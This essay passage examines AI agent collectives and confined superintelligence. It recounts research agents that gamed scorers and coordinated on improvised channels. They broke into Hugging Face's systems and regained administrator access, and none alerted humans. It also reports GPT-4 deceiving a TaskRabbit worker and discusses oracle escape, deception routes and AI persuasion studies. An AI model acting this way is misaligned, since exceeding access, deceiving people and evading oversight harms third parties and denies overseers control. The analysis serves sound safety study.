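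It also weakened restraint. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. Messages sometimes had the opposite effect. When an agent asked for consent to email a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. Some agents refused to join the attack. But METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

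*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the incident with agents that could not finish their tasks. One configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. When the line listed a different service, none of 70 agents posted.

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, each in groups of five copies. Each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions from a few measurements, and its score depended only on its own predictions. Some groups had a message board but were not told to use it. Google's Argon 4 averaged 0.943 out of 1 with the board, up from 0.629 without it. Argon agents sometimes asked each other to delay measurements until they had a joint plan. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each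 gained about 0.1, and the other ten models gained little or nothing. Three of the four Claude models never posted.

The researchers then replaced the board with a shared folder that the instructions didn't mention. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. When it contained a request for data from a fictitious agent, Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in every run that limited them to four or eight measurements per function. Apparently, the agents needed to see a message from another agent before writing their own. OpenAI's agents already had relevant experience, because the main research model had trained while the earlier board existed and its training had sometimes rewarded the use of improvised channels.

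This partly answers Wu and colleagues' question about how so many agents came to use the same board. The transcripts show agents finding traces of each other while they searched the software service for ways to cheat. They all looked there because they had similar training and similarly impossible tasks. Once one agent had posted a message, the practice could spread to others.

The agents were copies of highly capable general models, so, as with the Fermat proof, none of this is evidence about narrow systems. They could read a stranger's request, judge whether it was worthwhile and take over half-finished research, none of which a pricing program can do. In Eichhorn and colleagues' tests, models that scored higher alone also tended to post more, so this kind of group may require members with a lot of general ability. The incident shows what connection can add to general systems, but not whether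 a group of narrow systems could organize itself.

### A warning or a badly designed test

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, regards the incident as a major warning. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra felt that it was more than halfway from agents' cheating on tests six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra worries that a similar group could hide inside an AI company, disable the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer models as they arrive. Cotra expected agents to be able to start such an operation within about six months.

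"More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure this. Cotra also acknowledges that the agents in July made little effort to hide from people. But the scenario depends heavily on a group's goals outlasting its members, and there is some evidence of this. The agents had a new board within about two days of OpenAI erasing the old one. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found material the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

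Others see mainly a failure of system design. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, let supposedly isolated agents share a service, and let the evaluation continue after the June alert. It also omitted safeguards it used elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In its later tests, the instructions and software that surround its public products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

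The design clearly mattered, and OpenAI has since tightened isolation and monitoring. But bad design better explains why the agents had the opportunity than what they did with it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a rule against using shared services failed to stop the agents. The behavior also wasn't limited to one badly configured service. Wu and colleagues describe a separate episode in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, including answers to tasks and ways around restrictions. The two readings are compatible, and OpenAI both lists its design failures and calls the incident a "warning shot".

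Another objection is that words such as "swarm" and "altruism" make the agents sound like people. The agents used "swarm" and "collective" in their own reasoning, but this doesn't prove much, because language models learn such words from human writing. A simpler explanation is that each agent was trying very hard to finish its task and talking to others was useful. METR's data partly support this. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined, 97 showed interest in the scorer and only 21 in helping their peers or the group. An AI agent classified them, and METR did not check the classifications closely.

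The plainer explanation works well for agents that joined in the hope of learning something useful, but less well for those that ended their own runs so that others could learn something. *The Hermon Moment* observes that agents came to treat the group's expectations as reasons to accept losses. This claim requires only that messages about what the group needed changed what agents did, which the transcripts show. It doesn't require that the agents felt loyalty or anything else.

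### Moltbook

If connecting AI agents were enough to make them act as one, this should have happened on Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyzes over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents there. Each agent contributed roughly 124 posts and comments on average, about twice the average number of messages and files per agent in the Hugging Face incident.

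The study found many of the same statistical patterns as on human sites, for example in how popularity and discussions develop. But patterns like these don't require a common goal. A few posts can get most of the attention simply because agents see popular posts first.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found very few signs that Moltbook's agents changed each other. Agents that interacted did not become more alike, and feedback had little effect on what they posted. The researchers concluded that neither the number of agents nor the amount of interaction is enough to create a real society. However, *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that agents form distinct groups and organize without continuous human guidance. Even if that is right, a group whose members talk mostly to each other may have no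 joint project, let alone members who make sacrifices for one.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident had a problem in common, and Moltbook's agents generally did not. Eichhorn and colleagues' experiment suggests that having a common problem leads agents to communicate more once they have read each other's messages. With 16 measurements per function, groups of Sol agents posted about 3.5 messages per run before first reading one from a peer, whether or not they were working on the same functions. Afterwards, they posted 7.7 messages if they had no functions in common and 31.8 if they had all of them in common. Moltbook's agents also ran on older models than OpenAI's did, so the lack of a common problem may only partly explain why they never organized in the same way.

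## The argument that a disconnected superintelligence could act through people

The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed a network to reach it. A disconnected system would have to rely on the people who read its output. According to claim 2, disconnection would still not be enough to make a superintelligence safe. The usual argument has four premises:

1. A system worth building has output that someone reads.
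2. Readers act on some of what they read.
3. Readers can't fully check advice from a system far more capable than they are.
4. A goal that the readers don't share shapes the output.

The conclusion is that the system can bring about anything its readers are able and willing to do. This is slightly less than everything they could do, because they would refuse to do something obviously terrible. The danger depends on who the readers are. A system that helps schoolchildren with homework has much less reach than an identical copy that advises a finance ministry.

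The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4. If readers could check everything, they would follow only the advice that served their own ends. If no goal guided the advice, bad advice would be a series of mistakes, which might do great harm but would not push consistently in one direction.

### Where the argument comes from

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asks readers to imagine being prisoners in their own homes, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. The ten minutes a master spends reading a message would feel like 19 years to the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. He was replying to Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their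 results before using them, so premise 3 was already in dispute. The speed advantage is limited, though, because the prisoner learns nothing new about the masters until they reply.

A confined system that only answers questions later became known as an Oracle AI. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a short companion to a longer paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes several ways such a system could still do harm. It could persuade its users to give it more power, supply brilliant technology with undetectable flaws, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off.

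The paper still favors confinement as one precaution among several, because a physical box removes the means of escape that don't go through a person. People with opposing values could also agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately, while they would probably never agree on the values of a machine that acts for itself.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a simpler version in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* An AI buried in a dozen meters of concrete is "safe, but useless". Suppose instead that it can talk to one person, Alice, who uses it to produce new technology. Alice will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can act physically through her even if she isn't gullible. But Yudkowsky and Soares go too far in concluding that any access that makes the AI useful also makes it unsafe. Alice could ask only for things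 she can check, which would be less useful than miraculous new technology but far from useless.

### What the AI-box experiments tested

This argument is broader than the claim that a superintelligence could talk its guard into releasing it, though the two are easily confused. Yudkowsky tried to test the narrower claim in 2002 by playing the AI in private text chats. Another person played the gatekeeper, who would receive $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for not releasing the AI. The games lasted at least two hours, and both players had to keep the conversation secret.

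Both gatekeepers released the AI. People then began offering thousands of dollars, and three more games followed for much higher stakes. Yudkowsky reports in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that the AI won the first of these and lost the other two. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, even if the players were a random sample, which they weren't. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage describes playing two more games to find out whether an earlier win had been luck, and losing both.

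Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Because the conversations are secret, nobody else can judge whether the winning arguments would work outside a game. The gatekeepers knew that they were talking to a human, and they lost some money and perhaps some pride by giving in. A real gatekeeper might be risking everyone's lives, but would also have to hold out for years against something much more capable than Yudkowsky. It's unclear whether these differences, taken together, would make a real gatekeeper more or less likely to give in.

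The games also provide little evidence about the four-premise argument, because the rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game exclude the outcomes most relevant to it. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release it, so it doesn't win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a complex blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which a judge decides whether the gatekeeper has accepted a Trojan horse, and others in which the AI has to convince a committee, but he had no time to run them.

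Prisons show the difference between release and influence. Prisoners rarely talk guards into unlocking the door, but some crime bosses have run their organizations from behind bars, as Yudkowsky and Soares mention in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*

### What the human intermediary knows

A disconnected system could work through people in at least four ways, which differ in what those people know. Suppose an energy ministry asks a disconnected superintelligence where to build power stations. The system has an unnoticed goal of maximizing the world's computing capacity, so it recommends sites that suit new data centres.

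| Route | What the official knows | Why the official goes along |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The real purpose of the plan | The system has convinced the official that more data centres would be good |
| Payment | That the system favors these sites | The official gets something in return, such as forecasts that help with a promotion |
| Deception | A false account of what the plan does | The stated purpose, a steadier power supply, is a good one |
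| Trust | Very little, because nobody looked closely | The last six plans worked |

Persuasion is probably the hardest of the four, since the official knows what is going on and can object. Payment is difficult for a system without money, because it can offer only its output. Deception requires a plan that looks right to everyone who examines it. Trust requires only a good record, which any useful system will acquire.

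Trust can also turn into dependence. After ten years of following the system's plans, the ministry may have no staff left who can plan without it, and switching the system off would then be harder than living with some doubts about it.

The ministry could weaken premise 2 by putting more people between advice and action, for example by requiring three departments to approve each plan. This would help against persuasion and payment, because the system would have to persuade or pay people in every department, but much less against deception, because the others may also miss a flaw that one department can't detect.

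A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that shares the ministry's aims and one that gives good advice only until a more important question comes along would have the same record. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests checking a random sample of answers, chosen after the system has answered so that it can't behave well only on the questions people will check. If the ministry checks 1,000 answers out of 100,000 and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.3 percent of the answers are bad. But if one bad answer is enough to cause a disaster, a sample of that size has only a 1 percent chance of including it. The method also works only for questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and those aren't the questions for which they most need a superintelligence.

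The paper also suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie would work only if they all happened to tell the same one. This is reasonable, but current models often give the same wrong answer without communicating, so agreement between oracles might be weaker evidence than it appears.

### Which answers people can check

Premise 3 is false for some kinds of output. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 works. They don't have to trust the source of the numbers or even know what it was.

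Machine-checked proofs extend this to very hard problems. No mathematician had to read all of the Claude agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because Lean's proof checker verified it. People had to trust the checker and confirm that the statement at the top was Fermat's theorem, but they didn't have to trust the agents.

Designs are harder to check. Engineers can test a new battery for two years, but the tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought of, and a fault might appear in the third year. Testing can show that the battery stores electricity as promised, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people would also need to know that an invention does nothing else, which is much harder because someone has to think of what else it might do. A proof can rule out whole classes of unwanted behavior in software if someone has written a precise specification, but nobody has a complete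 specification for a battery in a house or a drug in a human body.

Policies are even harder to test. The ministry can build its power stations only once, has no identical country for comparison, and will have spent the money by the time the results are clear. Officials can still examine the reasons for a plan, but a superintelligence would probably be better at producing convincing reasons than they are at finding the flaws.

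A developer could therefore restrict a disconnected system to proofs and other output that people can check. This would greatly weaken premise 3, though the system might still influence people through its choice of what to prove. If it solved chip design problems quickly but reported no progress on AI safety problems, chip design would advance faster than safety research even though every proof was valid. Nobody could check whether the system had really tried to solve the safety problems.

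### A predictor without a goal

Premise 4 would be false for a system without goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues hope to build one, which they call Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and would have no preference about what happens as a result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world to pose the dangers of a rogue agent. Disconnection removes most of a system's ways of acting, and Scientist AI would also lack goals.

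Earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose instead to train the system inside the box in such a way that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. The design has two main features:

- The training data separate what people say from what is true. If a company's website says that a medicine is harmless, the data record that the company made this claim on a certain date, and the system has to estimate whether the claim is true. It should then treat the company's motives as something to explain and not as something to imitate.
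- Training never rewards an answer for its effects. Developers of current chatbots, by contrast, often reward answers that human raters like, which can favor flattery over truth. Even rewarding long-term accuracy would be risky, because a system could become more accurate by making the world more predictable.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The deployed system includes a guardrail that withholds any answer the predictor estimates would raise the chance of harm too much. To get past this guardrail, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors do this, and that nothing in the training favors those few.

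This result applies to a real system only to the extent that its assumptions hold there, and the component that would separate claims from facts is so far only a list of requirements. The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of a larger design and proposes adding partly independent controls around it.

Predictions can also change what they predict, even if the predictor has no goal. Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail this month. If it publishes no forecast, or a forecast of 10 percent, the chance of failure is 10 percent. If it publishes a forecast of 90 percent, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90 percent. Let f(p) be the chance of failure after the system publishes the forecast p. The forecast is accurate if

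f(p) = p

which is true here for both 10 and 90 percent. A system that aims only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either, although the bank's survival may depend on which one it publishes.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking a hypothetical question instead, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast. That question has only one right answer, 10 percent. But some hypothetical answers stop being true once people read them. A forecast of heavy traffic that would be right if nobody saw it may be wrong if everybody sees it and stays at home.

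The people who use a predictor also have their own goals. Someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to achieve some end, and carry out each answer. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this would turn the predictor into part of an agent, and proposes using another copy of the predictor to screen questions and answers for harm. If the screening failed, a disconnected system with no goals could still help someone do enormous damage. This possibility supports claim 2 without relying on premise 4, though the danger here comes from people who know what they are doing.

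### How much fits through the channel

The amount a system can tell its readers partly determines how precisely it could steer them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰ different messages, or about a million. If the system may also answer "undetermined", there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. English carries very roughly one bit per character, so a report of 60,000 characters could be any of about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ messages, a number with about 18,000 digits.

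If a system can influence a reader only through its messages, it can choose between at most as many courses of action for the reader as there are possible messages. A single yes-or-no answer allows two, and the reader can think through both before asking. A mathematics lab could make its channel almost this narrow by having a program check each proof, delete it, and report only whether it was valid. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow about a million combinations, which is too many to think through in advance, but they still contain too little information to convey the blueprint of a complicated machine. Resetting the system after every answer would also make it harder for the system to spread a plan over many answers.

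A narrow channel limits how precisely a system can steer people, but not how much harm an answer can do. If a health ministry asks whether a new vaccine is safe for everyone, one wrong "yes" could be a disaster. The people who ask the questions decide how much depends on each answer. By keeping the channel narrow, they also give up most of what they might want from a superintelligence, such as a cure for a disease, because it doesn't fit into twenty bits.

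### Too few possible actions

Even with a wide channel, intelligence can't always make up for a lack of possible actions. The best chess program would lose to a decent club player if it started with only its king and pawns. A disconnected system is similarly limited. People who are good at persuading others usually have something to give them, such as money, status or companionship. Famous leaders also had rallies, posters and often a public already looking for someone to follow. The disconnected system has only its output, and its readers know they are dealing with a confined machine and can walk away.

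The superintelligence would also need to know a lot about its readers to persuade them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that people may not be able to keep it from learning about them by limiting what they tell it, because every question they ask reveals something and they can't tell how much. But it could know them well and still fail to change their minds.

This is a good reason to doubt that any text could make a determined person do something terrible. It is a much weaker reason to feel safe from deception or misplaced trust, because in those cases the readers came for advice and already intend to use it. A disconnected system has few ways to act on its own, but its users keep asking it what to do. Their abilities still limit what it can achieve through them. If Alice has no laboratory, no advice will let her produce a new material this afternoon, although advice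 might persuade her to start raising money for a laboratory.

### Developers connect their models anyway

Developers are hardly trying to keep their strongest models disconnected. Yudkowsky and Soares, who used to argue against plans to keep AI in a box, now call the idea "rather quaint". They point out that companies train models on computers connected to the internet, let them run code, and give them access to users' email, photos and calendars, because connected products make more money. A developer that wants isolation may still fail to achieve it, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

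A superintelligence that is disconnected in the strict sense may therefore never exist. The argument is still useful, because none of its four premises requires disconnection. A connected system also has readers who act on its output and can't fully check it, so limiting its tools doesn't stop it from acting through people. This matters most when someone relies on such limits for safety, as when a company tests a new model in a sealed environment before release. The engineers may ask the model to help improve the software that will run its successor. If they copy the code out of the sealed environment and use it, the model has affected a connected system without being connected itself.

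## How far AI systems already influence and direct people

If a disconnected superintelligence could act only through the people who read its output, its danger would depend partly on how readily people act on what an AI system tells them. Researchers can't test this with a superintelligence, but they have measured how people respond to much weaker systems. Some experiments test whether a model can change people's opinions. Others, closer to everyday use, test how people respond when they ask for advice and the advice is wrong.

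Many people already ask AI systems for advice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82 percent had used AI to look something up, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Only 20 percent of young people in the United States, Canada and the UK used AI every day, compared with almost 40 percent in Brazil. These figures don't show how many people followed the advice they got.

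### Changing opinions

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate an issue online with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some of the opponents received personal data about the participant. With these data, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4 percent of the comparisons that weren't tied. Without them, its lead could have been due to chance, according to the 2024 draft, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. The 64.4 percent compares GPT-4 with human debaters and doesn't measure how many people GPT-4 won over or how far anyone's opinion moved.

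*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments that did measure this, using 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

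Personal data made little difference in these experiments, adding 0.4 points on average. This suggests that a system can persuade people without knowing them well, at least on political issues, where the same facts may work on many people.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a millionfold increase would add only about 9.5 points. By comparison, two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently after the initial stage differed by 3.5 points. This is some evidence against the view that persuasive power will rise sharply as models grow. But the models all argued in roughly the same way, so we can't use the trend to predict what a superintelligence could do with a method that nobody has thought of.

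### Against debaters and fundraisers

Until recently, studies comparing AI and human persuaders mostly used ordinary people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI with much stronger human persuaders. One group was the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. The researchers also hired professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

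| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Most of the debaters came back for a second round after practicing against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. They narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that AI beat human advocates, but the contest was much easier because it pitted an AI conversation against a 30-to-60-second video.

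The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. A limit on how much the AI may write would therefore have removed these models' advantage, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to confine a system. Such a limit would be less useful against a system that could choose its fifty words far better than a debater.

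The last of the 2026 experiments measured donations, because moving a slider on a survey requires no sacrifice. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average than a control group. Those who had talked with a canvasser gave 7 pence more, although the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is still a much smaller sacrifice than risking a career.

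The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first. Fading matters much more in an election campaign that starts a year early than when someone has to approve a plan the same afternoon.

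In these experiments, the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking with a person or a machine. People reading messages from a confined superintelligence would know that a machine wrote them, and might be more guarded. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

### Persuasive claims and true ones

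In the 2025 experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Of the 466,769 claims checked, 81 percent were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, which was the most effective instruction, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. This loss of accuracy makes AI persuasion more worrying, because a persuader that relied on true facts would at least leave its readers better informed.

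The false claims may not be what persuaded people, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it didn't become more persuasive. A model that makes many claims in a short time probably just gets more of them wrong.

The danger from a deceptive system depends more on whether readers notice the deception, and in the 2026 experiments they mostly didn't. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was correlated as strongly with false claims as with true ones. This supports the premise that readers can't fully check a more capable adviser, but only in a modest setting, where participants chatted for a few minutes about policies they had no power over. A ministry would have staff to check the facts, which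 would expose a false statistic but not necessarily a harmful plan built from true ones.

### Following wrong advice

People who ask for advice are easier to influence than people who want an argument. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give wrong answers to some of the questions.

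Participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one of the experiments, with 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7 percent of the time when it was correct and 79.8 percent when it was wrong.

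The participants had some reason to follow the chatbot. If the 25-point gain and the 15-point loss held generally, having the chatbot would improve people's accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5 percent of the time. Most current chatbots are right far more often than that on questions like these. But people in the habit of following a usually reliable adviser would also follow one that is reliable except on the one question where it has something to gain.

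Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came close to testing that case. In one of their experiments, students first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. On the first four, the assistant argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and the assistant always argued that the student was wrong. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share who ended up agreeing with the assistant's false answer to the fifth question:

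| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Student did not | 38% | 48% |

After giving students only four good answers that they could confirm, the assistant talked two thirds of them out of something they knew. Students who never learned the correct answers trusted an assistant that was always wrong about as much as they trusted one that was always right (the difference between 38 and 48 percent could be chance). Conversation made a large difference. When other students saw only a one-line message naming the supposed correct answer, at most a quarter went along with it.

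Across the experiments, students' trust in the AI tended to be high in the first conversation and to fall only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In a separate experiment with feedback, AI advisers persuaded people 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, so the result doesn't show that people prefer a chatbot's advice to their doctor's.

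The questions were puzzles with nothing at stake, and Jones and colleagues had picked ones that people find hard. An official choosing a site for a power station would take more care, but would also be in the situation described in the bottom row of the table for years, because nobody finds out quickly whether the advice was right.

### Whether warnings and explanations help

The obvious remedy, showing people why the system recommends something, can make them more likely to accept right and wrong advice alike, according to the research that *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) had a similar result when it compared a simple display of AI advice with a richer one. With the richer display, people were more willing to agree with the advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. They followed correct advice in 77.4 percent of cases, compared with 67.8 percent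 for the simple display, and rejected wrong advice in 35.4 percent, compared with 43.8 percent.

Other measures work somewhat better:

- Rewards and feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who earned 20 cents for a right answer and immediately learned whether they were right rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, up from 20 percent, as PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports. They still accepted more than half of it.
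- Training. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a role-playing exercise about how language models learn. It multiplied the odds that an AI persuader would succeed by 0.58. If the persuader would otherwise have succeeded half the time, it would then succeed about 37 percent of the time.
- Stated uncertainty and sources. People rely less on an answer when the model says it isn't sure, and sources can help them reject answers that are wrong.

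Admitting doubt protects users from a model's mistakes only if the model is honest. A deceptive model could sound certain, or admit doubt only where this didn't hinder its plan. Sources are harder to abuse because readers can look them up. Rewards and feedback don't depend on the system's honesty, but they require someone who already knows the right answer and could have given the advice instead.

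### People who do what an AI system asks

An AI system may also need a person to carry out a task without knowing what it is for. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which describes a test in which the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

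GPT-4 couldn't use a web browser, so a researcher operated the site for it. One small job can't show how often such requests would succeed, or whether anyone would agree to a riskier one. The worker had no particular reason to refuse, since solving a puzzle for a stranger is ordinary paid work. This is probably the most important point for larger plans too, because a system that can split a harmful project into ordinary jobs doesn't have to persuade anyone to do something terrible. A connected agent with a payment card could hire people for such jobs directly, while a disconnected system would first need someone reading its output to place the orders.

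People sometimes respond to AI output without being paid. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* mentions language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. It also mentions a model whose output accidentally led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. The parade case shows that people will act on text they have no reason to doubt, though the people misled lost only an evening.

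Attachment to a system can give people a reason to act on its behalf. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, partly to replace it with a model that flattered users less often. Many users demanded it back, which surprised some of OpenAI's researchers, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. GPT-4o had flattered its users without any plan to win supporters, but some of them still pressured the company that could shut it down.

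A protest attracts the most devoted users and reveals little about the rest. A system that did have a plan might get far more support, but the protest isn't good evidence that it would. In the Gallup survey, young people in most countries were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating than a high or a low one. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, although the survey can't show whether loneliness led to the AI use or resulted from it. Asking a company to bring back a product is also lawful, easy and in the interest of a user who misses it. None of this is evidence that users would break the law for a model or help it escape.

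### From an average participant to one official

The experiments measured averages over thousands of people, but the argument about a disconnected superintelligence may depend on one well-placed person. An average effect of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, in which case probably nobody would do anything drastic. It could also mean that 13 percent of people moved by 100 points, completely changing their minds, while the rest didn't move at all.

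A system's reach therefore matters as much as its skill. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one person in a thousand would do something seriously harmful after a conversation with a certain model. If the model talks to a single guard, the chance that it succeeds is 0.1 percent. If it talks independently to 3,000 people, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

That is a good reason to keep the number of readers small, even if nobody can make them immune. But harm follows only if the one person who agrees is also able to do it.

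The studies could easily underestimate what a superintelligence could do to a chosen person, because nearly all of them used conversations of a few minutes and none gave a model years of daily contact with someone who had come to depend on its work. They could also overestimate it, because the participants had volunteered to chat, made their decisions alone, mostly had little to lose by changing an answer, and often had no strong reason to resist, unlike a guard whose only job is to refuse a request. For an adviser whose users want its help, the results on reliance probably apply better than those on persuasion, because such users also start out willing to listen.

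## A network of narrow systems and a single AGI compared

A fair comparison of the dangers uses bad cases on both sides, because a network that works well and an AGI that does what people want are both useful. The network here consists of narrow systems, such as pricing programs and power grid controllers, that belong to many owners. The AGI is connected, has many tools, and pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want. In the table, "evidence" means an entry rests on real events or experiments, and "argument" means it rests on reasoning about something that hasn't happened.

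| | Network of narrow systems | Single AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest harm possible | Long breakdown of essential services in many countries (argument) | Extinction or permanent loss of human control (argument) |
| Speed | Minutes to years (evidence) | Slow while it prepares, then fast (argument) |
| Need for intent | None (evidence) | A harmful goal, though nobody has to have intended it (argument) |
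| Ability to plan around resistance | None, unless a person supplies it (evidence) | Strong (argument, with some evidence from current agents) |
| Ease of noticing | Easy for breakdowns, hard for slow damage (evidence) | Hard if it hides (argument) |
| Ease of switching off | Easy for one part, hard for the whole (argument) | Easy early on, hard once it has spread or people depend on it (argument) |
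| Chance of recovery | Good after small failures (evidence), uncertain after very large ones (argument) | Poor if it works against repairs (argument) |

The AGI column is based almost entirely on argument. The arguments may still be right, but anyone comparing the columns is comparing things people have seen with things they have only reasoned about.

### The reasons for the entries

Most of the differences come from the ability to plan around resistance, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls "strategic competence". A system that has it can anticipate how others will respond, allocate resources, and change a plan that isn't working. Narrow controllers don't have it. In the flash crash of 2010, a five-second pause in trading interrupted the fall because none of the programs was trying to keep prices falling. By contrast, after OpenAI erased its agents'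 message board, they had a new one within about two days.

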